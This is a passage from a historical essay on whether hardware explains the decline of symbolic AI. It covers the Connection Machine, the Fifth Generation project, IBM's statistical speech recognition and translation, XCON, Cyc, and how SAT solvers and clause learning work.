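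The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked for the company in the summer of 1983, was among the first to see another use for it. Hillis recalls in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* that Feynman wrote a particle physics program for the planned machine, worked through it by hand, and calculated that it would run faster than on a computer Caltech was building specially for the problem. The company's engineers also became interested in physical simulation. They added a floating-point unit for every 32 processors and support for Fortran in the next model, the CM-2. David Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point units and ignored the 64,000 simple processors.

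*Knowledge representation on the connection machine* (Evett, Spector and Hendler, 1989) reports that AI researchers were making little use of the Connection Machine, and almost none outside neural networks and computer vision. One exception was their own program, PARKA, which answered questions such as "How many trucks are yellow?" by spreading markers through a semantic network, much as Hillis had intended. *Massively Parallel Support for Computationally Effective Recognition Queries* reports that PARKA could find every concept with a given set of properties in tenths of a second, even in a network of more than 100,000 concepts.

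PARKA is good evidence against the claim that no symbolic program can use GPUs. The University of Maryland's *PARKA-CM* explains that every processor in the CM-2 either carried out the same instruction as the others or sat idle, which is also the main restriction on the threads of a GPU warp. PARKA ran well under that restriction because it only followed links between symbols and could follow thousands of links at once.

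### Neural networks on the same machine

Feynman also worked out how to run a Hopfield network, an early neural network that stores patterns and recalls the one closest to its input. With one processor for each unit, every processor would always be busy. Blelloch and Rosenberg (1987) reported the first measured results in *Network learning on the connection machine*. They used backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight in a network should change. Their program could handle 16 million connections and ran nearly twice as fast as on a Cray-2.

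Two years later Zhang, Mckenna and two colleagues at Thinking Machines published a faster method in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*. They trained a network with 65,536 weights to clean up noisy 16-by-16-pixel images of letters and other characters. They used 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of a full machine, and ran 64 copies of the network in parallel, each on a different image. One round of training took 1.66 seconds, a rate of about 2.5 million weight updates per second. After about 400 rounds, or 11 minutes, the network could restore most characters even when 30% of the pixels were random.

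Zhang and colleagues quote speeds of 250,000 connections per second for a Sun 3 and 35,000 for a Symbolics 3600. At those rates the same training would have taken nearly two hours on the Sun and over 13 hours on the Symbolics machine, and longer still if the quoted speeds leave out the work of adjusting the weights. The article's headline figure of 180 million connections per second is less reliable. It is an extrapolation to a full machine, it assumes enough training images to keep all the processors busy, and it covers only the forward pass, in which the network computes its output without learning anything. (IBM's experimental GF11 reached a measured 900 million with learning included, as Witbrock and Zagha (1989) reported.)

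### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation project was the most ambitious attempt to build parallel computers for symbolic AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 and spent roughly 50 billion yen (about $400 million) on it over the next ten years. Its researchers wanted computers that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. They based both hardware and software on logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and runs by deducing consequences from them, as in Prolog. They built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, but none succeeded commercially.

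It's hard to say what this outcome proves about symbolic AI. The project combined a new programming language, a new way of dividing up deductions and custom hardware, and any one of these could have caused the machines to fail in the market. The machines also had to compete with workstations that ran existing software and improved every year.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) claims that most of the specialised parallel machines of this period favoured logic programming in languages such as Prolog and Lisp, and were poorly suited to neural networks. The examples given are the Fifth Generation, the Connection Machine and two smaller projects, SPACE and the Ring Array Processor.

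Hooker is right about the Fifth Generation but only partly right about the Connection Machine. Hillis designed it for symbolic AI, and people could program it in a parallel version of Lisp. But searching a semantic network is different from logic programming, and neural networks ran very well on the machine. In a survey from the period, Refenes also says that symbolic AI had so far had the most influence on the design of parallel computers, but groups the Connection Machine with machines for neural networks. The Ring Array Processor is a bad example, since researchers in Berkeley built it to train neural networks for speech recognition.

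The Connection Machine's price better explains why so few neural network researchers used it. That still fits Hooker's broader argument that they lacked suitable, affordable hardware. But symbolic researchers couldn't afford a $5 million computer either, so the machine gave them little advantage.

### Why the machines did not last

Rule-based programs had too little work that could be done in parallel, which explains much of what happened to them. This can't be the general explanation, because PARKA had plenty of such work and the machine it ran on also disappeared.

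Competition from ordinary processors affected all of these machines, though not equally. Each of the 16 processors in Gupta's Encore ran about 0.75 million instructions per second, for a total of 12 million. Sun advertised its 1987 workstation, the 4/260, at 10 million. Instructions on the two computers did different amounts of work, but the workstation was clearly close to the whole Encore in speed, and its programs needed no queues or locks. If ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, the rate Thompson and Spanuth give for the period of fastest improvement, they would match the best parallel result in a little over six years and Tourney's 2.4-fold gain in just over two.

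This argument has a gap, however, because the Encore used standard chips, and its makers could put newer ones in the next model. Its users would then have had both the faster processors and the parallel speed-up. Only manufacturers that designed their own processors, such as Thinking Machines, had to keep up with the whole chip industry. According to the historical web page *connection machine*, Thinking Machines switched from custom processors to commercial microprocessors for the CM-5, announced in 1991, because the commercial ones were improving much faster. The decision took 18 months of argument. When the CM-5 was announced, it was slower than the CM-2, partly because its standard chips were late.

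The Connection Machine's largest problem as a computer for symbolic AI was probably a lack of applications. Hillis had designed it for programs with millions of facts, but people first had to write those facts. By the time the Maryland group had a collection of that size, it no longer needed the machine. The University of Maryland's *PARKA Publications* describes Parka-DB, a new version of PARKA that kept its facts in a standard relational database on disk. Parka-DB ran on a single processor, needed less than 16 megabytes of memory, and could answer complex questions about more than 2 million facts. Keeping the facts on disk made it only about 10% slower.

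Thinking Machines might have sold its parallel computers to businesses for searching customer records, and American Express did buy two Connection Machines. But according to Taubes, the company's leaders were already unhappy about having to serve general science instead of AI, and they had little interest in retailers' inventories. The company relied on DARPA, which had subsidised the sale of about 24 machines with $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue until then. The subsidies ended after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on them in August 1991. Thinking Machines lost $17 million the next year and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Most of its customers were by then using its computers for numerical work, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that symbolic programs had failed on those machines.

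## Publication counts and the change in speech and translation research

If symbolic methods had already lost their lead when Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, GPUs can't have caused the loss. Publication records give only a rough date for the change, because someone has to decide which papers count as symbolic.

### Topics in language research

Computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, has the most convenient record, since its main professional association keeps the field's papers in a public archive. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning analysed about 12,500 of these papers with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to appear in the same papers. They gave the label "probabilistic models" to a topic that included "model", "word", "probability" and "data", and "computational semantics"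 to one that included "semantic", "logical" and "John", a name common in example sentences. They kept 36 of the program's first 100 topics and added ten more by choosing words themselves. They calculated what share of the average paper each topic took up in each year.

Probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, while research on meaning fell steeply from 1978 to 2001. Both changes were well under way long before CUDA. The Lisp machine explanation also fits them badly, because research on meaning was already declining in the early 1980s, when laboratories were buying their first Lisp machines. Some of that early decline was probably a shift to other symbolic work, since papers on syntactic structure peaked around 1985. Unification grammars, which describe sentences using the same matching operation as Prolog, peaked around 1990, when Symbolics' product revenue had already fallen by almost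 half.

These counts follow subjects and vocabulary more closely than methods. The figures for meaning include word sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" refers to money or a river, which many researchers tackled with statistics. A topic's share can also fall while the number of papers on it grows. The counts also depend on which conferences the archive includes. Speech recognition rose sharply in 1989 and dropped after 1994 because the archive includes papers from a series of speech and language workshops that DARPA held from 1989 to 1994.

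In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) tracked which topics each author worked on, using about 13,000 papers from the same archive. They looked for periods in which the same pairs of topics kept sharing authors. A new period began in 1989 and lasted until 1994, while government agencies were testing researchers' programs against each other. Anderson and colleagues found that these tests brought new people into the field and linked its early topics to probabilistic methods.

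Many of the newcomers' methods came from speech recognition, a branch of electrical engineering that had used probabilities for years. Hall and colleagues listed the ten papers from 1988 that focused most on probabilistic models and classification. Six were about speech or had authors who had already published on speech.

### Citations and titles

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, covered more of AI. They searched the Web of Science, a database covering all the sciences, and collected 65,522 publications on symbolic AI and 106,278 on neural networks. They then compared how many publications each collection cited in each period. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks led from the mid-1990s.

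On the graph, symbolic AI loses its lead by the mid-1990s, more than ten years before CUDA, but the comparison omits the methods that replaced hand-written rules in most language research. The symbolic search used terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover", "Lisp" and "Prolog", and the neural network search used terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning", so a paper about another statistical method was usually in neither count. An engineering paper that fitted a small neural network to factory data counted as much as a paper by an AI researcher, and a paper that attacked perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, counted towards the neural network total. The graph is therefore better evidence that symbolic AI had lost its lead than of what had overtaken it.

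Title counts are simpler but miss more. Senator searched the titles of papers at AAAI, a leading American AI conference. In 1983 the organisers put 19 applications in a category called expert systems, but Senator found the word "expert" in only six of their titles, so a search for that word would have missed the other 13.

The titles from a sister conference on working applications are more informative, because until 1997 it accepted only papers on systems already in use. Up to 53 of its 108 papers from 1989 to 1993 had "expert" or "knowledge" in the title, compared with at most 14 of 51 from 1994 to 1996. Companies were evidently still putting symbolic programs into service several years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, by which time expert systems had disappeared from the titles at the main research conference.

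Senator also counted AAAI titles that mentioned large language models and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. A new term can spread through a conference this quickly, but these papers appeared long after symbolic methods had lost their lead.

### From rules to probabilities in speech

Speech recognition shows more clearly why researchers changed methods. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year project to build programs that could understand spoken sentences. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, the programs were meant to handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences, given cooperative speakers, a quiet room and an artificial grammar.

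Carnegie Mellon entered two very different systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Hearsay-II used separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, such as sounds, vocabulary and grammar, and the modules exchanged information through a shared store. Harpy combined all this knowledge into one large network and searched only the most promising paths through it. In the 1976 tests, Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences. Hearsay-II misunderstood 16% with a simple grammar and 26% with a harder one, and took two to twenty times as long as Harpy.

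Harpy ran on a PDP-10 that carried out about 350,000 instructions per second, and it took 80 times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it. A three-second sentence took four minutes and cost about $5. At Hearsay-II's speed, the same sentence would have taken between 8 and 80 minutes.

Harpy's success was only partly a victory for statistics. It took its network design from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system by James Baker that used probabilities throughout, but it left out the probabilities of moving from one point in the network to the next. KubeDojo reports that Harpy was the only system that met the targets. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, nevertheless calls Dragon clearly the best system in the project, though he gives no error rates and led a group at IBM that used Dragon's method.

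That method was the hidden Markov model. It treats a spoken word as a series of states, roughly one or more for each sound. The program can't observe the states directly. It receives only a stream of acoustic symbols, and each state has its own probability of producing each symbol. IBM used 200 symbols and recorded one every hundredth of a second. A toy model of the word "loan" might have just two states and two symbols, A and B:

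| State | Produces A | Produces B | Stays in the state | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the word | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| End of the word | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the program receives A, A, B. Either the first state produced two symbols and the second state one, or the other way round. The program multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results:

$$(0.8 \times 0.6)(0.8 \times 0.4)(0.9 \times 0.5) + (0.8 \times 0.4)(0.1 \times 0.5)(0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.076$$

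So "loan" would produce this sound about 7.6% of the time. If "loam" would produce it 10% of the time, "loam" is the better match on sound alone. But the program also uses the probability of each word given the two before it. If the speaker has just said "a home", and that phrase occurs 500 times in the training text and is followed by "loan" in ten of those cases, then "loan" has a probability of 2%.

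"Loam" never follows "a home" in the text. A probability of zero would guarantee a mistake if anyone ever said it, so IBM's researchers mixed in the frequencies of shorter phrases and single words. If this gives "loam" a probability of one in 100,000, the program compares 0.076 × 0.02 with 0.1 × 0.00001 and prefers "loan" by about 1,500 to one. In general, it looks for the words $W$ that best explain the sound $A$:

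$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

A standard procedure repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded speech more likely, so the researchers did not have to choose them by hand. The lender in the loan example adjusts the weights of a scorecard in much the same way. The procedure avoids much of the work of writing rules, but it requires recordings and text to learn from.

IBM attended the project's meetings but did not compete, so the 1976 tests did not compare its approach with the others. IBM also worked on a different problem. Jelinek estimates that IBM's first test language left the program with a choice of about seven words at each point, against about two in DARPA's. However, he describes the DARPA sentences as questions about ships, whereas Harpy's task was retrieving documents, so the figure of two may be for a different test. IBM's next system, Tangora, took dictation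 with a 5,000-word vocabulary and ran in roughly real time by 1984. Users had to pause between words, and the program needed training on each user's voice.

The strongest evidence for the new method is what happened at Carnegie Mellon, where Hearsay's developers could compare the approaches themselves. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, describe the group's later systems, Sphinx-I and Sphinx-II, both of which used hidden Markov models. In 1987 Sphinx-I became the first system to recognise speech without training on the user's voice, and in 1992 Sphinx-II was the most accurate in DARPA's tests. (Reddy led the group and Baker had built Dragon, so the account is not a neutral one.)

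Speech recognition systems kept using hidden Markov models when neural networks arrived. Until about 2010, the best systems combined these models with another statistical method, which estimated how likely each state was to produce a given sound. Deep neural networks then replaced that second method and reduced errors considerably. Neural networks in speech recognition therefore mostly replaced other statistical methods, because the field had abandoned rules some twenty years earlier.

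### Translation from parliamentary records

In 1987 some of the same IBM researchers began applying these methods to translation. Canada published its parliamentary debates, known as Hansard, in both English and French, so the researchers had a large collection of sentences with their translations. They matched sentences across the two languages by length, and Brown and Mercer (2013) recalled in *Twenty Years of Bitext* that this worked surprisingly well. The program then had to work out which words corresponded to each other.

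A collection of two sentence pairs is enough to show how. Suppose "the debt" appears with "la dette" and "the bank" with "la banque". At first the program treats every pairing within a sentence as equally likely. "The" therefore earns half a point for "la" from each sentence, and half a point each for "dette" and "banque". The probability that "the" produces "la" is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12} = 50\%$$

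"The" has only a 25% chance of producing "dette", but "debt" has a 50% chance, since its one point is split between two words. On the next pass the program therefore gives "debt" two-thirds of the credit for "dette", and "the" only a third. The probability that "the" produces "la" rises to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13} = 60\%$$

With more passes it approaches 100%. The program has learned a dictionary entry from text without being given either word's meaning. IBM's more complicated models also handled things such as word order, and the researchers initialized these models with estimates from simpler ones.

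To translate a French sentence, the program looked for an English sentence that was both likely on its own and likely to have produced the French one. Jelinek points out that the formula is the same as the one for speech recognition, with different variable names.

When the group submitted its first paper in 1988 to COLING, a large computational linguistics conference, an anonymous reviewer objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek remembers the paper being rejected, but Brown and Mercer say the conference accepted it. They must be right, because Hall and colleagues list it as a COLING paper among their ten papers from 1988.

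None of the researchers spoke French when they began. They later took a two-week course, and Mercer compiled a computer-readable list of the forms of 12,000 French verbs. The group also added bilingual dictionaries and hand-written steps that rearranged questions and complex verb tenses before translation. These additions improved the results, so even the pioneers of statistical translation found some symbolic knowledge useful.

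They also chose an easy language pair. Brown thought the method would have worked much less well on Japanese. He said of the group's translations that "it wasn't very successful until you guys fixed it up", meaning later researchers. The early results were promising but not decisive, so the quality of the translations can't fully explain why so many people adopted the approach.

### Data, tests and funders

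Lack of text had been one of the main obstacles. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and even a collection of 100 million words contains fewer than 0.1% of them. Collections anywhere near that size were hard to find in the 1970s. Brown and Mercer describe how the IBM group tried the company's manuals, then radio broadcasts in simplified English, then a million or so words of children's books that typists had copied for them. All of these had too many different words for the first experiments. Patents on laser technology finally gave the group about 1.5 million words with a vocabulary of only 1,000.

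Most of the larger collections came from organisations that had put text on computers for other reasons. Verbex, Brown's former employer, let IBM have 20 million words of Associated Press news, and a publisher of books for blind readers supplied 60 million. The largest collection, about 100 million words, was witness testimony that hundreds of operators had typed in for the US government's antitrust suit against IBM. These collections helped statistical programs far more than rule-based ones, because an expert could look through a few thousand sentences for a useful rule but could not read 100 million words.

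Shared tests made the advantage of statistical methods visible. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, explains that two attacks by John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, had harmed American research on speech and translation. In 1966, a committee he chaired persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, he compared speech researchers to "mad inventors" whose elaborate systems taught nobody anything. The new speech programme that Charles Wayne started at DARPA in 1986 needed protection from such criticism.

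Wayne gave every group the same task and the same training material, then scored their programs automatically on the same test. For speech, the usual score was the word error rate, which measures how much of the text the program gets wrong. According to Liberman, researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join without collecting their own data, and funders could see steady progress long before anyone had a product to sell. The tests became harder over the years, moving from vocabularies of 1,000 words to 20,000 and from text read aloud to telephone conversations.

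Testing does not in itself favour statistical methods, and symbolic researchers had asked for it first. The committee that designed DARPA's 1971 project, led by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, wanted public data for comparing systems. Rule-based programs could enter Wayne's tests too, but someone had to study their mistakes before they could improve, while a statistical program could learn from the training material overnight and adjust its probabilities to raise its score.

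IBM's head of computer science considered the translation work a luxury, and Brown and Mercer feared that the company would cut it. They won a three-year DARPA contract, which required them to publish their methods. In 1989 IBM also donated its matched Hansard sentences to a data collection for other researchers. Jelinek had meanwhile asked DARPA to support a national collection of text and speech. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which is based at the University of Pennsylvania and distributes such data.

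Data, tests and money arrived together, so publication counts can't show how much each contributed. Data was probably the most important, since IBM's researchers had switched to statistics years before Wayne's programme began. In *There's No Data Like More Data*, Moore likewise says the approach succeeded because systems trained on large collections readily outperform those that rely more on linguistic knowledge. The tests and the money better explain how the method spread from a few groups to the whole field.

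Some researchers also decided that the older theory had been wrong. When Eugene Charniak received a lifetime award for work in computational linguistics, he said that many in the field had taken a "false track" in believing that its mathematics was based on logic (Brown University, 2011). He was judging in hindsight, but researchers had disagreed about this earlier. Liberman recalls that in the late 1970s Ken Church, then a student at MIT, quoted a professor as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." By 1988 Church was at AT&T and had written one of the ten papers on Hall and colleagues' list.

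### Computers before GPUs

Hardware still mattered. Warren Weaver, a mathematician and science administrator, had proposed statistical translation in 1949, when ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, too few to hold the counts for a single page of text. The 1988 reviewer wrote that everyone had recognised the idea as a mistake by 1950, and Brown joked that the reviewer should have blamed "the force of crude computers".

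IBM chose speech recognition partly because it would take a lot of computation. Jelinek recalls that the company worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested speech as a way to use more. IBM's Tangora recognizer reached real-time speed only with several array processors, special units that sped up arithmetic on long rows of numbers much as GPUs do. Few universities could have afforded a comparable system.

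The later work also needed a lot of computation. Brown and Mercer recall that one language model, which predicted each word from up to twenty earlier ones, used about a year of processor time. Translating a ten-word sentence took ten minutes on the group's workstations. At Thompson and Spanuth's 48% annual rate of improvement, the same program could have translated it in one second about 16 years later, around 2006, without a GPU or a better method.

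The speed of desktop computers also limited how quickly commercial products could advance. Dragon Systems, which Baker helped to found, spent 15 years developing its dictation program. According to Huang and colleagues, the company aimed throughout to make the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, so it often chose a simpler method over a slightly more accurate one.

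Symbolic researchers could also use faster ordinary computers, and for a long time they had better access to them. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that a small circle of symbolic researchers, mainly at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, received 75% of the AI funding from DARPA and the US Air Force between 1964 and 1974. These researchers could also use large computers that were scarce elsewhere. Cardon and colleagues argue that as computing became cheaper in the 1980s, people outside this circle gained access to it, including neural network researchers. Cheaper hardware may therefore have hurt symbolic AI mainly by making computers available to its rivals.

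## What symbolic systems did with faster ordinary computers

Ordinary computers kept getting faster after the Lisp machines disappeared, and symbolic researchers could use them too. At Thompson and Spanuth's rate of 48% a year, computers become more than a thousand times as fast in 18 years. If slow hardware had been the main obstacle, symbolic programs should have recovered by about 2005. Some did flourish, but two of the most famous projects of the 1980s gained very little from the extra speed.

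### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the PDP-10 and the VAX, let customers combine so many optional parts that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked a necessary part or included parts that could not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, and Digital's attempts to automate the job with conventional programs all failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon began work on an expert system for the job, which the university called R1 and Digital called XCON. One of its rules, roughly paraphrased, applies when the program is assigning power supplies and a cabinet has room for one but none is available. The program then finds a power supply of the right voltage and frequency and adds it to the order.

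McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes how the rules accumulated. The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules, had taken one person three months to build, and could configure simple orders. McDermott showed experts its output for harder orders, discussed the mistakes with them, and usually came away with several new rules. He had guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had 750 rules, because special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. That autumn six experts spent about 58 hours checking the program's answers to 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than a human configurer would have worked out.

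Digital started using the program in January 1980 and then had to maintain it. Most of the engineers who took over knew little about AI, and none knew the rule language. Polit, who worked in Digital's AI group, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program alone. Digital later trained people for this work with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

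XCON's rules also went out of date quickly, because Digital kept bringing out new products. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, gives the same figures and adds that the rules drew on a database of about 20,000 parts. Stefik (1995) reports about 17,500 rules for 1989, with about 40% changing each year. This count is nearly three times the 1987 total, so it may include related programs, such as one that helped sales staff put orders together.

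| Date | Rules | Parts in database | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Under 100 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | 420 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | | Polit |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | | Polit |
| 1987–88 | 6,200 | About 20,000 | Neumann |
| 1989 | 17,500 | Over 31,000 | Stefik |

XCON seems to have been worth the effort. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of course notes from Middlesex University, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. Digital's own widely cited estimate was about $40 million a year. The two figures may cover different years or different sets of programs, and Digital had a reason to make its best-known AI project look good.

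### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting knowledge out of specialists and into rules was so slow and expensive that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A specialist had to notice a mistake and explain it, and a programmer had to write a new rule and check that it did not conflict with the old ones. A faster computer could shorten the test runs, but not the time the specialist and programmer spent on the other steps.

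More speed would have done little for XCON itself. Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A blind search would have had about 10⁴⁷⁷ sequences to consider, but the rules nearly always picked a suitable path the first time, so the program rarely had to backtrack. A computer a thousand times faster would have produced the same configuration sooner. In the same year, Soloway et al. called XCON's performance satisfactory and described the program as increasingly difficult to change.

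Neumann explains why the rules were so hard to edit. A rule states the conditions under which it applies, but not its place in a sequence. A configurer has to work in a certain order, since nobody can choose the length of a cable before knowing where the cabinets will stand. Over the years XCON's developers had used various tricks to force the rules into the right order and had made some rules serve several purposes, so anyone changing a rule could not be sure what its author had meant it to do. Digital responded by developing RIME, a new rule language that grouped rules by subtask and made the steps within a subtask follow a standard pattern.

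Specialists also could not supply everything a program needed. Neumann describes SICONFEX, a Siemens program that configured the operating system of industrial control computers. Specialists provided some 200 rules, but the developers had to add so many rules of thumb and guidelines of their own that the finished program was equivalent to several thousand rules.

The market for expert system software also suggests that acquiring knowledge was the bottleneck. Several companies sold "shells", which were interpreters without any rules, for customers to fill with their own knowledge. Senator reports that shells did not become a viable business because acquiring the knowledge was the major cost and customers wanted programs that already contained it. Phillips, who interviewed more than twenty people from the industry, lists inadequate and expensive hardware among the reasons AI companies struggled,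 along with inexperienced managers, products that did not work with customers' other systems, and tools that customers lacked the expertise to use.

Even a well-maintained expert system was brittle, meaning that its results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of its knowledge. Under the second rule of the loan program, an applicant's position is shaky after less than two years in a job and one missed payment. A surgeon who changed hospitals last month and once missed a payment while unconscious after an accident meets both conditions. A loan officer would see at once that the rule does not fit. The program has no knowledge of surgeons or accidents, and a programmer who adds a rule for this case will soon encounter another exception.

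### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought programs were brittle because they lacked common sense. His program EURISKO had won game tournaments by finding unconventional tactics, but it eventually stopped producing useful ideas. Lenat concluded that a program needed a vast amount of everyday knowledge before it could learn much on its own, and he proposed to write that knowledge down by hand.

This was too much work for a professor and a few students. According to Stanford Magazine, American technology companies that feared Japanese competition had set up a research consortium in 1982, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), with plenty of money for long-term projects. Lenat moved to MCC in Austin in 1984 and started Cyc there. He expected Cyc to begin learning by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments once people had entered enough knowledge.

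Cyc is a useful test of the hardware explanation because it remained in use long after its original machines and could benefit from faster computers. The first version ran in Interlisp-D, the Lisp used on Xerox's machines. One of the project's first programmers replaced it with a version for Symbolics machines that let several people add knowledge at the same time, and the team later moved the system off those machines too. The project became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994, and was still operating decades after Symbolics went bankrupt.

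Speed must have mattered to some extent. But the more facts a reasoning program holds, the more ways it can combine them, and this combinatorial explosion means that a faster processor extends the search only slightly. Lenat's plan also depended on Cyc becoming able to learn by itself, and there is no sign that a faster processor would have made that possible.

Slow knowledge entry is a more plausible obstacle, but Lenat's estimates suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. In 1986 he thought that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 2017 the team had spent about 2,000 person-years, in line with his higher estimate, and had produced some 24 million rules and assertions, almost 100 times his lower estimate. Many of the assertions are probably much simpler than the rules he had in mind, so the comparison overstates Cyc's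 progress. Still, Cyc's learning did not take off even with the amount of labour Lenat had asked for.

Nobody could say in advance how much common sense Cyc would need to reach its goal, or measure how far a half-finished version had to go. If the program failed to understand a newspaper article, its builders could always conclude that it needed more facts. This seems the most likely reason the project could continue for so long without either succeeding or clearly failing.

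Critics point out that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came, despite about 30 million assertions and $200 million. The programmer who had moved Cyc to Symbolics machines later doubted that knowledge bases compiled by hand would make much difference, but thought that combining symbolic methods with neural networks was important. Senator is kinder, and considers Cyc perhaps the most significant attempt of its time to write knowledge down systematically. Cyc did not produce the general intelligence that Lenat wanted, but its knowledge was evidently worth paying for in narrow fields. Cycorp survived on contracts for specialised applications, with perhaps half its money coming from the military and intelligence agencies until 2010.

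### How a SAT solver works

According to *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, configuration systems after XCON kept product descriptions separate from the problem-solving method, and SAP and Oracle were among the companies that offered them. Many of these systems use constraints. XCON's rules specified what the program should do next, but constraints specify only which combinations are allowed. A general search method then looks for a combination that satisfies all of them. To add a new disk drive, an engineer describes what it needs and does not have to work out when the program should consider it. The program has to search more, but a faster computer can do that work.

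SAT solvers are the purest example of this approach. SAT is short for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Each variable in the formula is either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause offers alternatives of which at least one must hold. Here is a made-up order for a computer in four clauses:

1. No disk drive, or a controller. (A disk drive needs a controller.)
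2. No disk drive, or a second power supply. (A disk drive needs that too.)
3. No controller, or no tape drive, or a fan. (A controller and a tape drive together need a fan.)
4. No second power supply, or no fan. (There is no room for both.)

Suppose the solver first guesses that the order includes a tape drive. This settles nothing else, because clause 3 still has two alternatives left. Next it guesses that the order includes a disk drive. The first alternative in clause 1 has now failed, so the second must hold and the order needs a controller. Clause 2 likewise forces a second power supply. In this step, called unit propagation, the solver accepts the last alternative in a clause once all the others have failed, then looks for further consequences. Clause 3 now requires a fan, which clause 4 forbids.

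An older solver would go back to its last guess, leave out the disk drive, and carry on without recording what went wrong. A modern one traces the contradiction back to its causes. Clause 4 failed because of the fan and the second power supply. The fan came from the controller and the tape drive, while the controller and the power supply both came from the disk drive. The tape drive and the disk drive are therefore enough to cause the contradiction, and the solver adds a fifth clause:

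5. No disk drive, or no tape drive.

This is called clause learning. The new clause follows from the other four, so adding it doesn't rule out any valid order. Since the tape drive is still in the order, the new clause immediately excludes the disk drive. The solver can then satisfy the other clauses by leaving out the controller and the fan.

Clause 5 saves little work in a formula with four clauses, but real formulas can have millions. Suppose the solver had made 20 unrelated guesses after choosing the tape drive and before trying the disk drive. An older solver might try the disk drive again each time it revised one of those guesses, reaching the same contradiction up to about a million times. A solver with clause 5 never tries the disk drive again while the tape drive is in the order.

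Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) recount in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* how clause learning took over in the late 1990s. Solvers of the early 1990s already combined guessing with unit propagation. The newer solvers added clause learning, jumped back over several irrelevant guesses at once, and used better methods to choose the next guess. Their data structures also let them ignore most clauses until a change might affect them, which saved many memory reads.

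### Old solvers on new computers

Faster hardware and better methods arrived together, so Fichte and colleagues ran an experiment to separate their effects. They took three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and tested all six on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 machine with 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many each one solved.

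| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 that old solvers averaged on the new computer. But both combinations solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better methods contributed at least as much as better hardware.

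The new methods' lead was narrow, and a different choice of problems and solvers could easily have reversed it. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had widely used them to tune their solvers, which favoured the new programs. The experiment also left out the largest recent problems, which the 1999 computer could not have handled, and all solvers that use several processors at once. Both omissions hid some of the new computer's advantages.

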